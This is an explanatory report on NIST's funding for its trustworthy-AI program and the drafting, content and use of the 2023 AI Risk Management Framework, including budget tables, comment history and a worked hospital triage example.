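# NIST's Funding for Trustworthy AI and the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework

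## What NIST does and why Congress asked it for an AI framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency, a non-regulatory part of the Department of Commerce. On 26 January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence and want to find and reduce the harm it may do. Congress had ordered the framework two years earlier, when NIST's AI work was a small program led from one of its laboratories. Because the program was so small, critics have argued that Congress gave NIST a large task and too little money for it. Judging that criticism requires knowing what Congress asked for and how much of NIST's total budget can go to a single program.

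### The agency and its computing laboratory

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress*, NIST traces its mission to the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress fix the standard of weights and measures. Much of its work still involves measurement standards. NIST keeps an atomic clock in Boulder, Colorado, and financial firms use NIST's official time to stamp hundreds of billions of dollars in transactions each working day. The agency also calibrates instruments and devises test methods. In *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Sargent (2022) counted about 3,000 employees, a slightly larger number of visiting researchers and associates, and seven research laboratories.

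One of the seven is the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), whose staff work on cybersecurity, cryptography, biometrics and software testing. ITL leads NIST's work on trustworthy AI. Its chief of staff, Elham Tabassi, ran the program and described it in September 2022 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Trustworthy AI* (2022). Tabassi was also the federal government's coordinator for AI standards.

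At NIST, "standard" can mean either a unit of measurement, such as the second, or a document, agreed by consensus, that sets out rules or guidelines for common use. In the United States, private bodies write most documentary standards, and companies adopt them by choice. Federal agencies send experts to the drafting committees and may cite a finished standard in a regulation or a purchase contract. NIST itself cannot fine a company or take a product off the market.

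The congressional paragraph that first called for an AI risk framework gives no reason for choosing NIST, but the surrounding documents suggest a few. Part of the difficulty with AI was measurement, since nobody had good ways to test whether a system deserved trust. NIST had also already published voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy that it could use as models, and in later testimony it grouped the AI framework with them. Finally, neither the White House nor Congress was asking for regulation. An agency with no power to punish companies could get them to take part more easily than a regulator could, though it could not make them follow the resulting framework.

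### What "trustworthy AI" meant before the framework

NIST set out its early view of trustworthy AI in *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on AI standards. The plan lists these characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety and accountability. An engineer might hope to test most of these. NIST was less sure about ethics and social effects. It reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover them, but doubted whether there was yet enough science to write the provisions.

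By then NIST had been testing systems of this sort for decades. In 1992 it started the Text Retrieval Conference, which gave search-engine researchers shared data for comparing their methods. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019. NIST's face recognition vendor test works similarly. Developers submit their algorithms, NIST staff run them on images the developers have not seen, and the agency publishes the error rates. Demand for the test was still growing in 2022, and congressional appropriators encouraged NIST to keep up with that demand.

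Tests like these measure how well a system does one job, but they do not give a hospital or a bank a way to decide whether a system is fit to use. NIST conceded in the plan that its existing evaluations were limited to particular domains. ITL's work broadened from about 2020. *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022, listed new research on bias, explainability, security and user trust, along with a series of reports. These included *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in AI* and reports on the psychology of explanation and on a vocabulary for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that trick or corrupt AI systems.

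### From executive order to statute

The mandate for the framework grew in steps over about two years. On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, on American leadership in AI. It gave NIST 180 days to produce a plan for federal engagement in technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" that use AI. The order did not mention a risk framework, and it provided no money, since a president cannot appropriate funds. All of its instructions were subject to the availability of appropriations.

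NIST asked the public for information in May, held a workshop, and released a draft plan on 2 July. More than 40 organizations commented on the draft, according to NIST's announcement of the final plan. NIST submitted that plan on 9 August, within the deadline. The plan sorted AI standards into nine areas. Some standards already existed in eight of them, but those for trustworthiness were all still in development. NIST also judged that standards for safety and risk management were at a formative stage and needed research first, and it warned that standards written too early can hold a technology back. The plan came closest to proposing the later framework when it recommended research to prepare for standard ways of managing AI risk.

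In March 2020, House members introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020). In July, the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts the annual spending bills, issued its report for fiscal 2021. The committee commended the NIST plan and, under the heading "Framework for Managing AI Risks", directed NIST to set up a process with outside stakeholders to identify the steps needed to develop such a framework. The committee set no deadline for the framework itself, but NIST was to have the process and a timeline in place within 180 days of the spending law's enactment and report on progress twice a year until the framework was finished.

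President Trump signed the spending law on 27 December 2020, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) recorded. The committee's instruction on the framework survived into the final agreement. Five days later, on 1 January 2021, the National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the annual defense authorization. Its section on NIST, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, turned a process into a product with a date attached. "Not later than 2 years after January 1, 2021", NIST's director was to "work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, in collaboration with public and private organizations. Congress specified that the framework should:

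- provide standards, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, among them explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias and ethics;
- include case studies of organizations putting it into practice;
- align with international standards where appropriate;
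- incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices;
- avoid requiring any specific technology product or service.

The second item was difficult because Congress wanted agreed definitions of fairness and ethics that would apply across every sector, and less than a year and a half earlier NIST had doubted that the science could support standards on ethical questions. Congress gave NIST two years to "work to develop" the framework, a looser requirement than publishing it. NIST released the framework 25 days after the two years ended.

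The framework was only one of the tasks Congress gave NIST. By 1 January 2022 NIST also had to produce guidance on voluntary data sharing between industry, federally funded research centers and agencies, and best practices for documenting the datasets used to train AI. It had to take part in writing AI standards. Other work was optional. The director "may" support measurement research on trustworthy AI and "may" produce curated datasets. In August 2022 Congress added permission to build testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems. The optional wording matters for a small program because an agency short of staff will do the required work first, and much of the measurement science was optional.

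A mandate in statute also lasts longer than one in an executive order. NIST's public list of its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, as updated in March 2026, still includes the 2020 Act. It marks President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave NIST further tasks, as rescinded in January 2025.

### How money reaches a laboratory

The 2020 Act is an authorization, a law that permits a program and may name a sum for it but provides no money. It named sums for NIST's AI work for each fiscal year (1 October to 30 September) from 2021 to 2025, starting at $64 million. To spend anything, NIST needs an appropriation, a separate law that provides money for a fiscal year. In the past, NIST's appropriations have fallen short of the authorized sums. Congress authorized funding for the agency's laboratory and construction accounts at a pace that would double them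 in seven years under a 2007 law, and in eleven years under a 2010 law. Sargent found that appropriations for those accounts rose 42.3% in the ten years from fiscal 2006.

The President's request comes between authorization and appropriation. For each program, the agency states the program's base, meaning the money and posts it already has, and asks for increases. Congress can ignore the request and often does.

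Congress funds NIST through three accounts, none of them specifically for AI. The account that pays for NIST's laboratories is called Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS). Appropriators give more detail in committee reports and in the explanatory statement that accompanies the final law, where they often set a minimum by writing "no less than" before a sum. In the statement for the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022* (2022), Congress set a minimum of $31 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science.

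A floor of this kind is not written into statute, but agencies treat it as binding. The 2022 statement directs them to follow its instructions and forbids them to cut any program it names unless the committees approve. Agencies also comply out of custom. In its fiscal 2021 report, the House Appropriations Committee reminded another Commerce agency of the "comity" between Congress and the executive branch in abiding by report language.

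A minimum spending requirement can still be vague. For fiscal 2021, the committee had proposed at least $10 million more for AI than in fiscal 2020, and the final agreement cut the increase to $6.5 million. But Schwarber (2021) pointed out in *Final FY21 Appropriations*, written for the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, that NIST's latest budget justification had not reported its fiscal 2020 AI spending. Without that figure, an outsider could not work out the minimum for fiscal 2021.

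NIST decides how to divide the minimum that Congress sets for AI. In the 2022 statement, appropriators set no amount for the risk framework. They told NIST to continue the work and to report within 180 days on its progress and the time needed to finish. The $31 million also had to cover resources for training, testing and comparing AI systems, and any expansion of the face recognition test. NIST could add money from elsewhere in the STRS account, but other programs needed that money too. That year appropriators also set minimums for quantum science, forensic science and cybersecurity, gave $2 million to research on a mineral that cracks concrete foundations, and expected NIST to pay for restarting a research reactor that had been shut since an accident in February 2021.

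The late appropriation narrowed the choices further. Fiscal 2022 began on 1 October 2021, but President Biden did not sign the appropriation until 15 March 2022. Agencies then had 45 days to submit their spending plans, and by that deadline seven months of the fiscal year had passed.

In the same fiscal year, NIST's total appropriation rose by nearly 20%, to $1.2 billion, but the increase was only 3% without earmarks, which are sums that Congress routes through an agency to named outside projects. Congress had just brought earmarks back after a moratorium of about ten years. Ambrose (2022), in *NIST Budget*, counted $163 million of them in NIST's appropriation, for 27 university-based projects.

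| Account (millions of dollars) | Fiscal 2021 | Fiscal 2022 | Earmarks in 2022 | 2022 without earmarks | Change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRS (laboratories) | 788.0 | 850.0 | 37.6 | 812.4 | +24.4 |
| Industrial services | 166.5 | 174.5 | 0 | 174.5 | +8.0 |
| Construction | 80.0 | 205.6 | 125.6 | 80.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,034.5 | 1,230.1 | 163.2 | 1,066.9 | +32.4 |

Most of the earmarked money had little to do with measurement. The largest project, $60 million for research buildings at the University of South Alabama's medical college, received nearly twice the minimum set for all of NIST's AI work. Another $17 million went to renovate a university library in Kansas. NIST had to oversee these projects but could not spend the money on its own programs. Without the earmarks, its construction account was flat, although the table shows it more than doubling. That year, the agency estimated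 its maintenance backlog at $834 million.

The laboratories received $24 million more, which brought the research account to $812 million, excluding earmarks. The administration had asked for $915.6 million. Any growth in the AI program had to come from that $24 million, in competition with the reactor and the other funding floors, or from money NIST took from existing work.

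## What budget records and testimony show about NIST's AI funding

For fiscal 2021 to 2025, Congress authorized about $391 million for NIST's AI work and provided a little less than half of it. The program had about $30 million a year while its staff were writing most of the risk framework. By fiscal 2026 it had $56 million. No single record lists these sums year by year, so several figures in the table come from comparing documents from consecutive years.

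| Fiscal year (millions of dollars) | Authorized by the 2020 Act | Base (posts) | Requested total (posts) | Provided (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | — | — | — | at most about 23.5 |
| 2021 | 64.0 | — | — | about 30 |
| 2022 | 70.4 | about 30 | 45 | at least 31 |
| 2023 | 77.4 | 30.4 (22) | 45.4 (38) | about 35 |
| 2024 | 85.2 | — | a share of a $20 million increase for four fields | about 35, plus up to 10 redirected |
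| 2025 | 93.7 | 35.0 (28) | 82.7 (72) | 51.0 (81) |
| 2026 | — | — | no increase | 56.0 (93) |
| 2027 | — | 56.9 (93) | 73.0 (127) | not settled |

Schwarber (2021) reported in *FY22 Budget Request* that the Biden administration wanted to increase funding for NIST's AI program by $15 million to $45 million, which implies funding of about $30 million in 2021. Congress had told NIST to spend at least $6.5 million more on AI in 2021 than in 2020. If NIST met that minimum, it spent no more than about $23.5 million in 2020.

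The best evidence for NIST's 2023 AI funding is the $35.0 million AI base in its fiscal 2025 request, which NIST calculated from a stopgap law that held programs at their 2023 level. The base in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* also came from a stopgap law, which is why it is slightly lower than the $31 million minimum that Congress set for 2022.

### How far the money fell short

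The 2022 minimum was 44% of the authorized sum, and the 2023 figure was about 45%. The President's requests also fell short, at 64% of the authorized sum in 2022 and 59% in 2023, so NIST would have remained well below the authorized level even if Congress had granted both in full. Congress then turned down most of each requested increase. It provided about $1 million of the $15 million increase requested for 2022, and between $4 million and $5 million of the same increase requested for 2023.

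NIST's *FY 2024*, a summary of the administration's budget request for that year, lists one increase of $20 million for AI, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications together, with no separate increase for AI.

These comparisons support the charge of underfunding, but authorized amounts are a poor measure of what the work would cost. The 2020 Act raises the amount by 10% each year, which looks more like a growth formula than an estimate based on specific tasks. The money was also meant to cover all the work the Act required or allowed NIST to do, including datasets and measurement research. NIST delivered the framework within weeks of its two-year target with less than half the authorized money.

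A funding shortage was more likely to hurt the optional work, especially the testing of AI systems. In its fiscal 2025 request, NIST forecast that with the requested increase it would evaluate three benchmarks on newly built AI testbeds in 2025 and twelve in 2029. Without the increase, it expected to evaluate none in any year. Agencies write such forecasts to win money, so the zeros are not neutral evidence, but they do show which work NIST was prepared to tell Congress it would leave undone.

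### What the 2023 increase would have paid for

The fiscal 2023 request is the most useful for judging the framework's needs, because NIST sent it to Congress while the framework was still in draft. Of the $15 million increase it requested, NIST wanted $10 million for AI standards, performance measures and tools, partly through a planned "AI Collaborative Institute", a consortium that would run testbeds and regular benchmarking. The other $5 million was for research on building trust in AI and on using it in communications, manufacturing, building controls and materials discovery.

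Half of the $15 million would have left the agency as grants. Salaries accounted for much less:

| Planned use of the 2023 increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Grants | 7.50 |
| Communications and utilities | 1.48 |
| Services from outside government | 1.44 |
| Salaries | 1.38 |
| Research contracts | 1.00 |
| Equipment | 0.81 |
| Staff benefits | 0.45 |
| Other | 0.94 |
| Total | 15.00 |

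The salary figure is low partly because NIST expected hiring to take time, so it counted the 16 new posts as 12 full-time staff in the first year.

Ten of the 16 posts were for specialists who would apply machine learning to materials, manufacturing, industrial controls, communications or infrastructure. Three were for computer scientists, two for administrative or technical support, and the remainder for part-time work in statistics and mathematics. None of the job titles refers to risk management, and NIST did not mention the framework in its justification for the increase. If Congress had approved the whole $15 million, NIST would have gained more AI research and better testing, but perhaps few additional people to write or explain the framework.

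The fiscal 2025 request was closer to the framework's subject. NIST sought a $47.7 million increase, partly to help organizations using the framework, which had by then been out for more than a year. The 44 posts it wanted that year included ten for social scientists and four for program managers.

### What the AI budget line counts

The AI budget line had an unusually large amount of money for each post. The fiscal 2023 bases compare as follows:

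| Program | Base (millions of dollars) | Posts | Dollars per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.4 | 22 | 1.38 million |
| Quantum science | 46.8 | 60 | 0.78 million |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 81.9 | 113 | 0.72 million |
| Bioeconomy | 20.5 | 50 | 0.41 million |
| Advanced communications | 24.9 | 69 | 0.36 million |

Even if all 22 AI staff had earned the highest salary listed in that request, their pay and benefits would have totaled about $4.5 million, or 15% of the base. The rest must have gone to grants, contracts, equipment and overhead, or to staff whose posts NIST counted elsewhere. The request breaks down the proposed increase but not the base, so outsiders cannot tell which.

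Two years later the AI base was $35.0 million and 28 posts, while quantum science had $54.0 million and 64 posts. That difference does not by itself prove that Congress neglected AI, because quantum physicists need expensive instruments and NIST had a long record in the field. The administration's priorities had also shifted by then. For 2025 it requested increases of $47.7 million for AI and $13.9 million for quantum science.

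The line is also broader than the program that produced the framework. ITL led the work on trustworthy AI, but the job titles in the 2023 request suggest that the line also covers materials, engineering and communications research, for which NIST has other laboratories. The request does not list ITL's share of the $30 million.

Some of NIST's support for trustworthy AI went to universities. In May 2023 NIST announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which it funds together with the National Science Foundation. Its partners are the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. NIST described the institute in its fiscal 2025 submission but did not say what share of the cost it pays.

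The federal program for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) publishes a second set of official figures, the annual account of AI research spending by agency that the 2020 Act requires. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) covers actual spending for 2021, enacted funding for 2022 and the request for 2023. It counts AI research across subject areas including robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data, so a robotics project that uses machine learning can count even if NIST pays for it from another budget line. This wider definition gives NIST a higher total than the AI line does. Comparing a NITRD figure for one year with a budget-line figure for another will therefore show false growth or cuts.

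Neither set of figures shows how much the framework cost. Congress set no amount for it, and NIST did not request one in the 2023 budget. Most of the cost was probably staff time and workshops, while the companies and advocacy groups that submitted comments paid for their own work. The budget documents do not rule out the possibility that NIST had enough money for the framework but too little for its other AI duties.

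### The 2024 cut and the AI Safety Institute

In late 2023 the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST that was to test advanced AI systems. A few months later Congress cut NIST's laboratory funding from $890 million to $857 million for fiscal 2024, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by one of the agency's budget planners (Szakal, 2024). NIST was to redirect up to $10 million of the $857 million to the Institute.

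Despite the cut, the laboratories' account (STRS) grew by 13%, from $953 million to $1,080 million, because earmarks in it rose from $62.5 million to about $223 million. The increase in the total therefore did not reflect growth in NIST's research budget.

Szakal listed 16 programs that NIST would keep at their 2023 funding levels, including quantum science, cybersecurity and forensic science. Work not on that list therefore had to absorb the $33 million cut and supply the Institute's $10 million. AI as a whole gained from this arrangement, but it is less clear whether the older program at ITL did, since the Institute had a separate job and some of its money may have come from existing AI research.

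Both sides of the argument over funding can cite the 2024 figures. Critics can point out that the government gave NIST a prominent new task without new money for it. But NIST also moved money toward AI while cutting other research that year, so AI fared better than most of the agency's work.

The administration responded to the shortage by requesting a $47.7 million increase for fiscal 2025, which Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, defended in testimony to Congress in May 2024. Congress did not provide the increase, and a full-year stopgap law kept laboratory funding at $857 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) described a plan to put $10 million of that money into AI and $8 million into quantum science.

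### The condition of NIST's buildings

Some complaints about NIST's funding concern its buildings. Congress directed NIST to commission a study of its two main campuses from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The study came out in February 2023, two weeks after the framework. Thomas (2023) reported in *Study Sounds Alarm on Decaying NIST Facilities* that power outages had destroyed a $6 million electron microscope and that a water leak had ruined another worth $2.5 million. Part of a steam line failed and caused an explosion that could have killed anyone nearby. The study committee estimated that such problems cut researchers' productivity by 10% to 40%, depending on the laboratory.

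The committee blamed years of insufficient funding and found no fault with NIST's facilities office. It concluded that over two decades both the requests and the appropriations had fallen short of what the buildings needed. It endorsed a plan to spend $300 million to $400 million a year on construction over 12 years, plus $120 million to $150 million a year on maintenance. Congress had provided $130 million for maintenance in fiscal 2023, $10 million more than NIST requested, and nothing for new construction on the campuses.

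Thomas also described a meeting that month where Locascio told NIST's main advisory committee that the agency's Maryland headquarters building, meant for about 500 people, was "basically shut down". She had not worked in her office there since November. The shutdown coincided with the framework's final months of drafting.

In March 2024 the Washington Post connected the decay of NIST's buildings to AI, reporting black mold, blackouts and unreliable internet connections at the agency responsible for AI safety. The decay does affect AI work, but the effect is hard to measure. Leaks and unsteady temperatures do the most damage to delicate instruments, which AI researchers seldom need. However, they do need power and fast networks, and Ambrose had reported in 2022 that NIST's problems extended to its computer networks.

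The condition of NIST's buildings, however, is weak evidence about the AI program's budget. Congress pays for the buildings through the construction account, so NIST could not have repaired them by spending less on AI, and a larger AI program would have had to work in the same buildings. Maintenance funding also moves independently of AI spending. It fell from $130 million to $88 million in 2024, when NIST was directing more money to AI.

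### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration kept AI among NIST's priorities while proposing to shrink the agency. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) contained no increases for any program. It proposed to cut laboratory programs by $125 million, or 17%, and to eliminate 556 posts, partly so that NIST could invest in AI and quantum science. By May 2025, according to Szakal, NIST had already lost about 420 employees through resignations, early retirement and cuts to probationary staff.

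Congress rejected most of the proposed reduction. *NIST Budget Update*, a March presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), lists laboratory funding for 2026 as $844 million, about $13 million less than the year before. NIST planned to protect AI and several other fields and spread the cut across the rest of its research. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that AI funding rose from $51.0 million to $56.0 million. The larger amount was 6.6% of laboratory funding, compared with about 3.8% in 2021.

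The number of AI posts appears to have nearly tripled, from 28 in the 2025 base to 81 in the later record for that year. Most of the increase probably comes from a change in counting, because NIST reorganized its budget categories for the 2027 submission and was losing staff at the time. Quantum science posts also rose, from 64 under the old categories to 141 under the new ones. The dollar figures are easier to reconcile. The old quantum base of $54 million plus the planned $8 million equals the $62 million now on record. For AI, the old base plus the planned $10 million equals $45 million, which is $6 million less than the amount now on record. The money redirected to the Safety Institute in 2024 may explain the difference.

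The size of the appropriation did not hold back NIST's AI program in 2025. NIST committed only $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI that year, and had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for the program's 81 posts. It committed almost all of its quantum science money. The departures and the late budget may have slowed the AI program, and NIST planned to catch up by committing $70.0 million in 2026.

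Outside groups continued to ask for more funding. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, including the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee (ARI 2026). They cited the framework's wide adoption as proof of what NIST could do and urged Congress to raise NIST's AI funding above the 2026 level, which they put at $55 million, but they named no target. Like most such letters, this one was about future work and contained no evidence that a lack of money had harmed the framework.

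The administration also asked for more AI funding in its 2027 request. AI is the only NIST program that would get an increase, from a base of $56.9 million to $73.0 million, while quantum science would be cut by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. The entire AI increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI's funding would grow from $11 million to $27 million, and it would use the money to test advanced models, including Chinese ones, for their abilities and for threats to national security. Funding for all of NIST's other AI work, including ITL's, would stay at about $46 million.

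Congress has not yet decided on NIST's funding. The House version would give the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the administration requested, and add $275 million in earmarks, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bills on 12 November, and the deadline for a funding law is 11 December.

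## How the framework was written and what it tells an organization to do

NIST wrote the framework in 18 months, with a small staff and a lot of unpaid outside help. The document lists 72 outcomes for an organization to aim for when it builds, buys or uses an AI system. NIST lets each organization choose which outcomes to pursue and how much risk to accept.

### The drafts and the comments on them

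NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a web page that the agency updated as the project went on, covers most of the main steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with part of a companion Playbook |
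| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |
| 30 March 2023 | First complete Playbook |

While developing the framework, NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations. It published the comments on the drafts, so outsiders can compare what commenters asked for with what NIST did.

One of the clearest changes was to the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) sorted these qualities into three classes. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience were "technical" characteristics, which designers control directly and can test by standard methods. Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias were "socio-technical", because they depend on people as well as machines. Fairness, accountability and transparency were "guiding principles".

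Six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, called the split between technical and socio-technical risks "problematic" in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). NIST had dropped the split by August. Its second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has a single list of seven characteristics, and people have to use judgment in choosing how to measure any of them. Under the March scheme, an engineer could have treated accuracy as purely technical, even though deciding which errors are worst depends on how they affect people.

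The Berkeley group also asked for more on catastrophic risk. NIST's concept paper had discussed unlikely but severe outcomes and the need to keep "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" aligned, but the agency left that passage out of the March draft, and Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to restore it. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, also asked for more emphasis on low-probability risks. In August NIST added a sentence advising organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can reduce the risk. The final text includes a version of that sentence but not the words about aligning more powerful systems.

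Several smaller edits also match the Berkeley group's requests. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) pointed out that a phrase about showing a "deployed product" to be safe could suggest that testing can wait until after release. The final text refers to the system "to be deployed". The response also objected that the August draft called for measuring only "the most significant risks", since an organization might be able to fix several lesser ones cheaply. The final version partly addresses this objection. Organizations start their measurements with the most significant risks, but the subcategory on responding to risks still covers only those they consider high priority.

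NIST turned down other suggestions. A reviewer at the consulting firm Avanade complained that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan and that only people, not systems, can be accountable, but NIST kept both terms in the list. The comments are limited evidence of influence because they show what people requested but not why NIST acted, and several groups may have wanted the same change.

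Some of the edits made the document friendlier to business. In August NIST added "pro-innovation" to the qualities it wanted the framework to have, and replaced a section on risk "thresholds" with one on risk "tolerance". In both the March and August drafts, NIST wrote that the framework was not a compliance mechanism, though in March it added the qualification "to be used in isolation". NIST dropped this statement from the final text but still says there that the actions are not a checklist.

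### How NIST defines risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but it gives no formula. The consequences can be good or bad, so managing risk includes looking for benefits, though most of the text is about harm.

NIST groups possible harms by who or what suffers them. Harm to people includes injury, lost rights or job opportunities, and discrimination against a group. An organization can lose money, data or its reputation. Harm to an ecosystem is harm to a larger interconnected system, such as the financial system, a supply chain or the natural environment. NIST added environmental harm in the second draft, another change the Berkeley group had requested.

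The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI describe what an organization should look for in a system:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so under expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack, and copes with unexpected changes or fails gracefully |
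| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means for their purposes |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting what it reveals about them |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with discrimination and other harmful bias |

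NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy. These characteristics can conflict. A more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and the loss may be worse for some groups than for others. According to NIST, analysis can reveal such a tradeoff, but resolving it depends on the values at stake. The agency asks organizations to make the choice openly and be able to justify it.

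Congress had asked for common definitions of these terms, and NIST supplied some of them. It took its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety from international standards. It wrote that fairness standards are "complex and difficult to define" because perceptions differ between cultures and uses. It sorted bias into three kinds: systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias in data and algorithms, and human bias in how people read a system's output. These categories help an organization search for bias, but two organizations can follow the framework and still disagree about whether the same system is fair.

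### The core functions, the Playbook and profiles

The second half of the framework contains what NIST calls the Core, four groups of tasks that it divides into categories and then subcategories.

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies, assign responsibility and build habits of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establish what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect | 5 | 18 |
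| Measure | Test the system and track its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks, then monitor the system and respond to failures | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organization, while the other functions usually apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then move to Map, but they can work in any order and repeat steps as a system changes. They can also adopt some subcategories and ignore others.

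Each subcategory describes a result. In Measure 2.11, for example, NIST asks an organization to assess the fairness and bias concerns it found under Map and to record what it learns. NIST does not specify a test, a sample size or a passing score. A bank and a car maker can therefore use the same subcategory, but it gives neither of them a method for doing the work.

The Playbook, a voluntary online companion, fills some of that gap. For each subcategory, it gives background, suggested actions, points to document and further reading. Under Map 1.1, the draft Playbook suggested that teams consider the tasks they intend a system to perform "along with unanticipated purposes". When NIST released that draft in August 2022, a spokesperson told the federal technology news site FedScoop that it had guidance for two of the four functions and that staff were working on the others. The two were Govern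 and Map, so reviewers of the framework's second draft had no Playbook guidance on measuring a system or responding to its risks.

A profile is a version of the framework fitted to one sector, technology or use, such as hiring or fair housing. Cross-sectoral profiles cover technologies or activities common to many industries, such as large language models. An organization can also write a current profile of what it does now and a target profile of what it wants to do, and use the gap between them to plan its work. NIST provides no template for profiles.

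### An example: a hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital is considering software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need treatment. Its staff might choose these 14 subcategories:

| Subcategory | What the hospital records |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.6 | The tool's entry in an inventory of AI systems |
| Govern 2.3 | The executive responsible for decisions about its risks |
| Govern 6.2 | A fallback if the vendor's system fails, such as triage by nurses alone |
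| Map 1.1 | The tool's purpose, users and setting, and the laws that apply |
| Map 1.5 | The hospital's risk tolerance |
| Map 2.2 | What the tool cannot judge, and how nurses will check its output |
| Map 5.1 | The likelihood and severity of each harm, such as rating a heart attack as minor |
| Measure 2.3 | Test results from conditions like those in its own emergency department |
| Measure 2.6 | Whether the remaining safety risk is within the tolerance |
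| Measure 2.11 | Error rates for different groups of patients |
| Manage 1.1 | The decision to go ahead or not |
| Manage 2.4 | Who can switch the tool off, and when |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan, including how staff can override the tool |
| Manage 4.3 | Errors after launch, and whom the hospital told about them |

Most of this is ordinary good administration. The hard part is Map 1.5, where the hospital has to set its own risk tolerance, which NIST defines as readiness to bear risk to achieve an objective. The hospital should follow any law or medical guideline that sets a limit. If none exists, NIST says only that the hospital should define a "reasonable" tolerance.

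For example, suppose the department sees 50,000 patients a year and 1,000 of them need immediate treatment. Without the tool, nurses wrongly rate 2% of those 1,000, or 20 people, as less urgent. The hospital decides to accept the tool only if it misses no more than 1%, or 10 people a year.

Staff then run the tool in the background for two months, without letting it affect anyone's care. About 167 urgent patients arrive in that time, and the tool catches every one, but that is too few patients to show that its miss rate is within the hospital's 1% limit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, when a test finds no errors in a number of cases, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, which here is 1.8%. Staff would need about 300 urgent patients without a miss, or nearly four months of testing, to show that the tool meets the limit. Checking the same limit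 for a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take about three years.

Under Manage 1.1 the hospital could extend the trial, reject the tool, or buy it and have a nurse confirm every low-urgency rating. It could also accept the uncertainty and record that decision. Another hospital could set its limit at 3% and approve the same software on the same evidence, and both would be following the framework.

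### Objections to the design

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had commented on both drafts. In *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published the day the framework came out, EPIC credited NIST with covering more kinds of harm, including risks to racial equity, and expected the guidance to improve practices at most businesses. But it stressed an "urgent need for regulation or legislation" to make AI systems more accountable.

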